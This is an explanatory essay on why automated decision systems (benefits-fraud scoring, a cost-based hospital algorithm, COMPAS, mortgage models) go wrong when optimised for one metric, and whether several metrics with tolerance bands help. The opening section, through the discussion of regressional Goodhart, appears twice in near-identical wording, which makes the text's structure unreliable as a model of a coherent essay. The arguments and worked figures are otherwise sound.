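# Several metrics and tolerance bands as a safeguard against optimising a single value in automated decisions

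## What goes wrong when a decision system optimises one number?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or ranks cases for an official to decide. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to screen applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to select claims for closer review. Developers usually optimise a system for one number, such as the share of correct predictions. That number is an imperfect measure of what people care about, and raising it can make other things worse. One proposed safeguard is to judge a system by several numbers and to declare beforehand an acceptable range for each, called a tolerance band. It is not obvious whether this prevents the damage or only makes it easier to see. Answering that question requires knowing how the damage comes about.

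A hypothetical benefits office pays thousands of claims a month and overpays some of them because they contain a mistake or a lie. Investigators have time to check only a fraction, so the office buys a tool that gives each claim a risk score by comparing it with past claims. The highest-scoring claims go to an investigator. A claimant whose claim is flagged may have to find old bank statements, and the office may hold back her money until the investigator has finished.

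### Metrics, proxies and optimisers

A metric is a number computed from a system's behaviour and used to judge it. Suppose the tool has processed 1,000 claims and the office later learns the truth about every one.

| | Overpaid claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics all come out of this table:

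- The base rate is the share of claims that really are overpaid: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The selection rate is the share that the tool flags: 240 of 1,000, or 24%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the tool wrongly flags: 180 of 900, or 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share of overpaid claims that the tool misses: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are overpaid: 60 of 240, or 25%.

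It is easy to mix these up. A false positive rate of 20% sounds bearable, yet three out of four claimants whom this tool flags have a correct claim, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones nine to one. (A real office would also struggle to fill in the "not flagged" row, since nobody investigates those claims unless the office checks a random sample.)

The tool's accuracy, the share of all claims it sorts correctly, is 78%. A tool that never flags anything would score 90%, yet it would be useless because it would catch no overpayments. If the office judges tools by precision alone, the best score goes to a tool that flags only the claim it is surest of and misses the other 99 overpayments. If the office judges them by false negative rate alone, the best score goes to a tool that flags everybody. These examples are extreme, but they show narrow optimisation, which means raising one metric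 at the expense of other things that matter.

Many metrics are also proxies for something valued that is hard to measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention clicks as a proxy for what people like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. They also describe researchers who looked for early signs of stroke in patient records and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies predicted it. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code for stroke, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. The benefits office has the same problem because its tool learns from what past investigators found, and there are no findings for the claims they never opened.

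An optimiser is anything that searches for the highest score, whether software or people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its measured error, which, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, makes the measure a target by definition. A developer may then train a hundred versions of the tool and keep the one with the best test result. The managers of the office also optimise if they set a yearly goal for recovered overpayments and pay bonuses for meeting it. Optimising one number can go wrong even without machine learning. Thomas and Uminsky cite the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of lasting customer relationships. Under heavy pressure to increase cross-selling, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent.

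### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. Central banks had looked for monetary figures with a stable relationship to inflation and made those figures their targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The law's popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is a little too strong, since plenty of targets remain somewhat informative.

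In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric that someone optimises in its place.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. Selecting cases with a high M then means selecting partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. If goal and error are both normally distributed (bell-shaped) with the same spread, a case that scores 20 points above the average on M is on average only 10 points above it on G. In the benefits office, many of the claims with the highest risk scores owe their rank to a typing error in the income field, so investigators find fewer overpayments than they expected from the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone, describes this as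 seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount the high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. I think the two views are compatible because they concern different things. Discounting corrects the office's expectations, but the office still cannot tell which high scorers were the lucky ones.

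## What goes wrong when a decision system optimises one number?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or ranks cases for an official to decide. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to screen applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to pick out claims for a closer look. Developers usually build a system to optimise one number, such as the share of correct predictions. That number is an imperfect measure of what people care about, and improving it can make other things worse. One proposed safeguard is to judge a system by several numbers and to set an acceptable range for each in advance, called a tolerance band. It is not obvious whether this prevents the damage or only makes it easier to see, because that depends on how the damage comes about.

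A hypothetical benefits office pays thousands of claims a month, and some contain a mistake or a lie that makes the office pay too much. Investigators have time to check only a fraction of the claims, so the office buys a tool that gives each one a risk score by comparing it with past claims. The office flags the highest-scoring claims for investigation. A flagged claimant may have to find old bank statements, and the office may withhold her money until the investigator has finished.

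### Metrics, proxies and optimisers

A metric is a number people compute from a system's behaviour to judge that system. Suppose the tool has processed 1,000 claims and the office later learns the truth about every one.

| | Overpaid claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics all come out of this table:

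- The base rate is the share of claims that really are overpaid: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The selection rate is the share that the tool flags: 240 of 1,000, or 24%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the tool wrongly flags: 180 of 900, or 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share of overpaid claims that the tool misses: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are overpaid: 60 of 240, or 25%.

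It is easy to mix these up. A false positive rate of 20% sounds bearable, yet three out of four claimants whom this tool flags have a correct claim, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones nine to one. (A real office would also struggle to fill in the "not flagged" row, since nobody investigates those claims unless the office checks a random sample.)

Maximising one metric can lead the office to choose a useless tool. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the tool sorts correctly, is 78% here. A tool that never flags anything would score 90% but find no overpayments. If the office goes by precision alone, the best score goes to a tool that flags one near-certain claim and misses the other 99 overpayments. If it goes by the false negative rate alone, the best score goes to a tool that flags everyone. These examples are extreme, but they show how narrow optimisation raises one metric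 at the expense of other things that matter.

Many metrics are also proxies for something valued that is hard to measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention clicks as a proxy for what people like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. They also describe a medical case in which researchers looked for early signs of stroke in patient records and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies predicted it. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code for stroke, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. The benefits office has the same problem, because its tool learns from past investigators' findings, which cover only the claims they opened.

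An optimiser is anything, software or human, that searches for the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its measured error, which, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, makes the measure a target by definition. A developer then trains, say, a hundred versions of the tool and keeps the one with the best test result. The office's managers also optimise if they set a yearly goal for recovered overpayments and pay bonuses for meeting it. Such targets can cause harm even without machine learning. Thomas and Uminsky cite the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, as a measure of lasting customer relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise it, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent.

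### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. Central banks had looked for monetary figures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a little too strong, since plenty of targets remain somewhat informative.

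*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a metric, M, in place of the true goal, G, can go wrong.

Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting cases with a high M selects partly for high G and partly for errors that happen to raise M. When G and the error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, a case 20 points above average on M is, on average, only 10 points above average on G. In the benefits office, many of the claims with the highest risk scores owe their rank to a typing error in the income field, so investigators find fewer overpayments among them than the scores led them to expect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, treats this form as seemingly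 the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because discounting corrects the office's expectations but doesn't identify which claims scored high because of an error.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those used to learn the link between metric and goal. Sometimes the model was too simple, like a straight line that fits a curve only over a short stretch. Sometimes the relationship changes beyond a certain point. For example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. In the benefits office, a tool learns from households with one or two employers that each extra employer raises the risk. It then gives its highest scores to people with fifteen short gig jobs, although the past data contain almost nothing about such people. According to *Embedded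 Agency*, this problem is harder to anticipate than noise because the change in behaviour is abrupt.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when the people in charge act on the world instead of only selecting from it, and their action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. In the benefits office, managers notice that late paperwork goes with overpayment, so they send out reminders. The paperwork then arrives on time and the risk scores fall, but the overpayments do not change.

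*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a supposedly historical story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In the benefits office, fraudsters learn that the tool treats round sums as suspicious and start claiming a rent of 613 instead of 600. Hospitals have also gamed waiting-time targets.

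Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric for simplicity, and say in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. They don't argue the point, but it is an early reason not to expect too much from adding more metrics.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the harm from optimising too hard depends on how often very large errors occur. They too treat the metric M as the goal G plus an error, and look only at the options with the highest M. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between metric and goal among these options fades extremely slowly. If very large errors are more common, the correlation can drop to zero, which makes further optimisation useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law), or turn negative, which makes it harmful (the strong form).

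For errors of that heavier kind, they derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call excellent, the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. The developer who keeps the best of a hundred versions of the benefits tool is taking the top 1%, and would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes that error and goal are independent, so it is unsuitable as an engineering tolerance. But it suggests that a metric can correlate very well with the goal in a validation report and still be a poor thing to maximise.

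### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from American hospitals. Many run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

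The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and hospitals treated the result as a prediction of need. The cost predictions were sound. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who compared predicted with actual costs would have seen almost no racial bias.

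Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with how ill patients were. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more kidney failure than White patients with the same score. This was because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the lower spending, the researchers point to obstacles such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those automatically referred rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

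Using cost to measure illness comes closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant describe as a metric with an ignored additional cause. Cost depends on access to care as well as illness, so selecting for high cost also selects for good access. The resulting error is worse than ordinary noise because it mostly affects one group.

To see how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome to predict. The percentages describe the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

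| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are defensible, but a developer who looked only at the first column of percentages would choose the one that leaves out the most Black patients. Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each score level.

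Cost was the measure at every stage where somebody optimised. The model was trained to predict cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also used cost to compare the ten most widely used algorithms, and the programmes themselves were partly intended to save money. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. The right check needs little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compared the same three outcomes using only 1,024 patient records.

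The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combined index of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new version still maximised one number, though a better one, rather than using several metrics with limits. Checking a second metric, chronic illness, had exposed the original problem.

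### Tolerance bands

A tolerance band is the range of values of a metric that someone has declared acceptable. It may have a floor, a ceiling or both. The benefits office might set a ceiling of 10% on the false positive rate, a floor of 30% on precision, and a band from 5% to 15% on the selection rate, because its investigators can't handle more than 15% and would have too little work below 5%. The tool in the table above fails all three, with a false positive rate of 20%, precision of 25% and a selection rate of 24%. A hospital could have set a ceiling of 10% on the difference in chronic illness between Black and White patients with the same score, and the cost-based software, at 26.3%, would have failed.

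A tolerance band is different from what statisticians call a tolerance interval. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) defines a tolerance interval as one that captures at least a stated proportion of a population with a stated level of confidence. *tolerance*, a paper on software for such calculations, gives the common form as x̄ ± ks, where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation, and k depends on the proportion, the confidence level and the sampling error. Suppose the office records its false positive rate for 50 weeks and finds a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the weekly rates are independent and roughly normal, k is about 2 for an interval that covers 90% of weeks with 95% confidence, and the interval runs from 17% to 23%.

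The 10% ceiling is a judgement about what is acceptable, whereas that interval describes what happens. Data could not have produced the ceiling, because someone had to decide how many people with correct claims the office may investigate. Here the tool is steady and predictable, but it exceeds the ceiling almost every week of the year.

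## What does an ethical assessment gain from several metrics?

An office that wants to set limits on a tool must first choose which metrics to limit. In the hospital case, a racial bias that was hidden when looking at cost alone became visible when chronic illness was also measured. People who argue for several metrics want to make such discoveries routine. Some of them also believe an idea like fairness is too broad to measure with a single number.

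### A list instead of a score

Thomas and Uminsky propose that organisations judge a system by several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people the system affects most. Their example is diversity at technology companies. The share of new employees from under-represented groups is a very limited measure, because many companies hire such people and then drive them away. An assessor would also want to know how often these employees are promoted, how long they stay, how much of the company they own, and how many harassment victims have signed non-disclosure agreements. Even with these figures, the assessor should listen to what employees say about working there.

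Thomas and Uminsky want these accounts because a list of metrics covers only the problems that somebody thought of. They quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at the *New York Times*, who points out that nobody can foresee everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance what to measure. A claimant might tell the benefits office that its letter arrived in a language she can't read. The office's error rates would not have shown this, but once the office knows, it can count how often it happens.

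They also advise against reducing the list to one score. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of the share of overpaid claims that a tool flags and the share of correct claims that it leaves alone. The office's tool flags 60% of overpaid claims and leaves 80% of correct ones alone, so it scores 70%. A more aggressive tool that flags 90% and leaves 50% alone also scores 70%. A manager who sees only the combined score cannot tell that, per 1,000 claims, the aggressive tool finds 30 more overpayments and puts 270 more people with correct claims under investigation.

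### Metrics that contradict each other

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) go further and defend keeping metrics that no system can satisfy at the same time. They distinguish two kinds of conflict.

Conflicts *within a concept* arise when several metrics are meant to measure the same thing. If each metric is treated as a test that a model passes or fails, the metrics are inconsistent when no possible model passes them all, leaving aside trivial cases such as perfect prediction. Fairness is the usual example, because when base rates differ, some common definitions of it provably cannot all be met exactly. Political neutrality is another example. An institution can be neutral in its procedures, aims or effects, and the philosopher John Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was impossible.

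Trade-offs *between concepts* involve two different things, such as accuracy and privacy. If A and B are metrics and h is a model, there is a trade-off when, for some limit b,

sup{A(h) : B(h) ≤ b} < sup A(h).

Here "sup" is the highest value that any model can reach or approach, so under the formula, limiting B lowers the best achievable A. Suppose 10% of claims in one district and 30% in another are overpaid, and the office requires the same share to be flagged in both. By a theorem that Dai and Xiao cite, the two districts' error rates must then add up to at least 20 percentage points. Other fairness rules can have little effect on performance. In several public-policy tasks, precision hardly fell when researchers evened out the share of true cases that a model found in each group.

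The two conflicts call for different discussions. People may disagree about which fairness metric to use because they disagree about what "fair" means, but they may have to trade accuracy against privacy even when they agree on what both terms mean.

Dai and Xiao argue on normative grounds that each metric represents one group's understanding of a concept. They draw on Isaiah Berlin, who held that human values are plural and sometimes irreconcilable, but no less valid for that. If an assessor keeps precision and the false negative rate but drops the false positive rate to avoid a contradiction, the assessment no longer reflects the views of people whose idea of fairness depends on false positives.

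The evidence for this is too thin to support the argument. Dai and Xiao cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need, especially within their own group. This research shows that people disagree about fair distribution, but not that either group has a view about false positive rates. A list of researchers' formulas represents the public only if somebody has asked the public, so involving affected people, as Thomas and Uminsky advise, can't be optional.

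The epistemic argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about games. Many games have rules and many have winners, but no single feature belongs to all games and only to games. Dai and Xiao think the same is true of fairness, so any one formula captures only part of it. They compare fairness with intelligence, for which psychologists have devised tests of reasoning, emotional understanding and practical skill. Someone who takes all these tests learns more about their intelligence than someone who takes only one.

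This is a good reason to use more than one metric, though Dai and Xiao's conclusion, that the best attempt to capture a concept includes every possible metric, is too strong. A badly designed test of intelligence adds confusion. They also concede a good deal when they answer the objection that diversity is what helps, rather than contradiction. They would prefer diverse metrics that agreed, and they accept contradiction because diverse metrics almost never do. The claim that remains is more modest than the paper's title, but useful: an assessor should not delete a metric merely because it conflicts with another. Instead, Dai and Xiao recommend explicit tolerance ranges for how far the metrics may diverge. (They claim as well that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more reliable on new data, which is a question for experiments.)

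### Two complaints about COMPAS

The best-known conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS still satisfies other criteria such as calibration, which means that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

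Invented numbers show how both findings can be true. Here a tool gives only two labels, so precision can play the part of calibration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

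A judge who looks only at flagged defendants finds that 70% reoffend in either group, so the flag means the same thing for everyone. But a defendant who is not going to reoffend has a 30% chance of being flagged in group A and a 13% chance in group B. The judge and the defendant can both be right because they are asking different questions about the same tool.

COMPAS would have passed an assessment that reported only calibration and failed one that reported only false positives. With both metrics, an assessor can at least see that the system's fairness is open to dispute. That dispute has gone on for years. Narayanan lists a dozen works on whether unequal error rates matter, and adds that the debate made little difference to the public, who seemed to find ProPublica's figures convincing without further argument.

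### Beyond fairness formulas

Both COMPAS metrics compare groups, but a system can also do harm unrelated to differences between groups. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (Lee, Floridi and Singh, 2021) starts from five common principles of AI ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (whether people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it). Fairness belongs to only one of these, justice. Yet the software toolkits developers use to check a model's ethics mostly test it against a few fairness formulas and return a pass or fail.

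In lending, a test based on a single fairness metric can miss losses of welfare and autonomy. A bank can raise a disadvantaged group's approval rate by lending to people who can't repay. The fairness metric improves, but those who default get a worse credit score and have more trouble borrowing later, so the people the bank wanted to help end up poorer. Some lenders also assess people without a credit history by looking at their web browsing and location. This may help them get a loan, but it can reduce their autonomy because they give up privacy that other borrowers keep.

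Sometimes autonomy even justifies a less accurate model. American credit reports drop many missed payments after seven years. Lenders then predict defaults less accurately, and borrowers who paid on time in those earlier years get no advantage from it. People still widely accept the rule because it gives borrowers a fresh start.

Lee, Floridi and Singh therefore propose Key Ethics Indicators, which are measurable statements of ethical goals, modelled on the performance indicators that companies already use. Their procedure has six steps:

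1. Define success in ethical terms, including the harm from each kind of error and any basic rights at stake.
2. Identify the inequalities that affect the outcome, such as differences in wealth, talent or treatment by employers.
3. Identify biases that entered while developers built the model, for instance through the way they collected data.
4. Choose remedies, which may have nothing to do with the software. A lender might advertise in neighbourhoods it has neglected.
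5. Turn the goals into metrics, build several models and calculate the trade-offs.
6. Select the model that best fits the decision-maker's values, and record the reasons.

They illustrate the last two steps with an earlier study of mortgage lending by Lee and Floridi, which compared five algorithms on two indicators. The study measured financial inclusion by the total expected value of loans, and minority access by the denial rate for Black applicants. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better on both indicators than naive Bayes, a simple probability model. The choice between a single decision tree and logistic regression was harder because the tree led to $15.6 million more in loans, equal to 103 loans of median size, but raised the denial rate for Black applicants by 3.8 percentage points.

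That is easier to debate than two rival fairness scores, because it is expressed in dollars and refused applications. But the example is much narrower than the theory. It has no indicator for autonomy or for what happens to borrowers who default. The total value of loans is also an odd measure of inclusion, since a bank could raise it by giving bigger mortgages to rich people.

Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, warn more generally that people may never agree on what ethical concepts mean, and that most metrics for them are only proxies for something richer. They still think such metrics are worth having, and propose scores based on whether a system's decisions meet a given ethical standard. One of their case studies evaluates criminal risk tools for utility, rights violations, fairness and transparency. Neither of the COMPAS metrics covers rights violations,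 so including them adds a concern, although someone has to decide what qualifies as a violation before counting them.

### How many separate checks does a long list contain?

A list of thirteen metrics may be less thorough than it looks, because many of them may check the same thing. Miron, Tolan and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making* (2020). Two datasets covered reoffending, one with 4,753 young offenders in Catalonia and the other with the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. The other two covered credit, with 1,000 German borrowers and 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers.

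On each dataset, they trained seven kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. They tried 30 versions of each kind, kept the best, and repeated the process with ten random seeds. They calculated thirteen metrics separately for each group, such as men and women, and looked at which metrics rose and fell together across groups and models. The metrics formed two or three clusters.

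Miron and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which replaces many metrics with a few weighted combinations, called components, that preserve as much of the variation as possible. One to three components were enough to explain the variance between groups. On average, the first explained 69% of it and the second 26%.

Four of the thirteen metrics can be found by subtracting another metric from 100%. For example, a tool that misses 40% of overpaid claims catches 60%. An assessor who knows a group's size, base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate can calculate almost all the others. The exception is the area under the curve, which summarises performance over every possible threshold. An office that publishes all thirteen metrics for each group therefore publishes about four separate facts, along with the group's size.

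An assessor can't assume that two metrics are enough, because the clusters that Miron and colleagues found did not carry over from one situation to another. The pattern for sex in the Catalan data correlated at 0.91 with the pattern for sex in COMPAS, but within COMPAS the patterns for sex and race correlated at only 0.30. A short list of metrics that works for one comparison may therefore not work for the next, even with the same defendants. The components are also hard to use in an ethical argument because they have no specific meaning. A defendant would find it harder to object to 0.4 of one metric minus 0.2 of another than to a false positive rate.

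Other work suggests choosing a short list of metrics for each case. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) describes a method for doing this with a given set of training data and type of model. The method samples many models with different fairness values, estimates how the metrics correlate, and picks a small subset to represent the rest. *Fair Enough* (2021), which groups fairness metrics over seven datasets, recommends keeping one metric per cluster when its members agree on whether a dataset is fair, and one for each verdict when they disagree. Clusters can differ sharply. All seven datasets came out "unfair" on the coefficient of variation but "fair" on the between-group Theil index, although both are inequality measures.

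These fairness metrics may also no longer move together once someone makes one of them a target. Miron and colleagues found the correlations in ordinary models that were trained to predict well, without any attempt to raise one fairness metric at the expense of the others.

Still, the redundancy finding should change what goes on the list. All thirteen metrics depend on the tool's predictions, the recorded outcomes, or both. If the records measure the wrong thing, as they did in the hospital case, applying another formula to them won't reveal the error. A new source of information is therefore usually more useful than another ratio calculated from the same data.

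### Do the numbers say anything about people's lives?

Narayanan objects more fundamentally that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a hazy connection with what happens to people. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole arrangement of officials, rules, appeals and software, and it is a category error to treat it as a property of the software alone.

Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Many people would still object to locking someone up for a crime they might commit later. In hiring, bias audits have become standard practice, but as far as Narayanan knows, vendors have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Given enough applicants, a tool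 that scored them at random would pass a comparison of selection rates, even though they would still have had to perform for a machine to get a job in a shop or call centre.

His most direct evidence comes from Kentucky, where White defendants benefited more than Black defendants when the state introduced risk assessments. The gap arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores themselves. Within a single county, Black and White defendants saw similar increases in release. No metric computed from the algorithm's scores alone would have predicted this gap.

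Narayanan himself thinks fairness metrics are useful as diagnostics, and he gives a few cases in which a disparity led to a change. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding gender bias in it, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He counts these as real successes, though few, and credits public scrutiny and legal pressure as well as the metrics.

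A better reply is that Narayanan's examples mainly count against lists containing only group fairness metrics. Repeating the video test with and without the bookshelf would give an alarming metric too. Researchers learned what happened in Kentucky by counting what judges did. The benefits office could record how many flagged claimants win on appeal, or how many weeks an innocent claimant waits for her money. Narayanan also wants more measurement of this sort, including the costs of human oversight and appeals. So his argument supports using several metrics, provided some measure what happens after the software produces its score.

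One important part of the objection still applies to tolerance bands. Narayanan says that fairness metrics should never become constraints that a system must satisfy, and a strictly applied tolerance band is such a constraint. Suppose the office wrongly flags 30% of correct claims in one district and 10% in another, and sets a ceiling of 5 percentage points on the gap. It can comply by wrongly flagging more people in the second district until the rate there reaches 25%, which makes nobody better off. If the office had used the original 20-point gap as a diagnostic, it would have investigated why the first district had so many false alarms. A ceiling on each district's false positive rate would block this workaround, but the office might then find another.

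### Which harm matters more?

Several metrics can settle some choices without ranking values. In the mortgage example, the random forest beat naive Bayes on both indicators, so a lender judging by them has no reason to choose naive Bayes. But neither the decision tree nor logistic regression beats the other on both, and more data about the two models cannot show whether $15.6 million in loans is worth a 3.8-point rise in denials. Lee, Floridi and Singh raise the same problem for fairness metrics when they ask whether a 3% gain on one is preferable to a 5% gain on another.

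More metrics can make the decision harder. With one metric, an office picks the tool with the highest score, but with eight it may find that each tool scores highest on at least one. The conflict between these qualities existed before anyone measured it, and an office that hides it by using a single metric is still choosing between them.

Narayanan thinks such choices should be made through politics. In 2016, journalists found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. A fairness metric can measure the disparity, but how much of it is acceptable depends on how far a company should make up for a history of segregation, and scholars have no special authority to decide that.

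The office may not be able to rank the harms in advance, either. Narayanan cites a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can't usefully state how much they value freedom against security in general, and that they discover this by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom is right, the office should look at two or three real tools and their results before it fixes any limits, because a limit that seemed reasonable beforehand may require far greater sacrifices than anyone would accept. The office then risks setting the limits to suit the tool it already prefers.

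Research can sometimes help by putting liberty and safety on one scale, which neither of the COMPAS metrics does. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people who posed that much risk. But other respondents might have answered differently, and someone still has to decide whose answers should count.

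## How do tolerance bands change which system is chosen?

Suppose a benefits office has agreed on its metrics and must now use them to choose among three new tools. In the table, the false-positive gap is the difference in false positive rates between the office's two districts. The last column shows the share of correct claims whose payment each tool would delay.

| Tool | Precision | False-positive gap | Correct claims delayed |
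|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 9 points | 6% |
| B | 0.58 | 4 points | 5% |
| C | 0.55 | 1 point | 4% |

If the office looks only at precision, it buys A. Five common methods also use the other two columns, and they don't all lead to the same tool.

### Adding everything up

Developers who want to optimise several metrics usually combine them in a weighted sum. For a tool x with precision P, gap G and delays D, the score is

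score(x) = P(x) − w₁G(x) − w₂D(x),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the gap and the delays matter. With both weights at 0.2, A scores 0.62 − 0.018 − 0.012 = 0.590, B scores 0.562 and C scores 0.540. The office now counts fairness and delay, and it still buys A. Compared with B, A loses 1.2 points for its larger gap and extra delays, but gains 4 points for its precision.

A weight works like an exchange rate. With a weight of 0.2, the office accepts five more points of gap for each extra point of precision, with no limit on the total gap. A tool with a 40-point gap could be chosen if it were precise enough.

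The weights are also hard to choose. If the two weights are equal, A wins when each is below about 0.67, B wins between there and 0.75, and C wins above 0.75. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, doubts that users could justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over, say, 0.67 and 0.33. The office would have just as much trouble justifying 0.7 over 0.65, though that choice determines whether B or A wins.

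Weights are less arbitrary when all the metrics are in the same unit. In Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, an interactive exercise about loan applications, a lender earns $2,800 from each customer who repays and loses $9,000 on each who defaults. It maximises profit by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above 76%. But the demo also introduces a disadvantaged group whose creditworthy members get fewer loans than other creditworthy people, and nobody has a dollar figure for this disparity.

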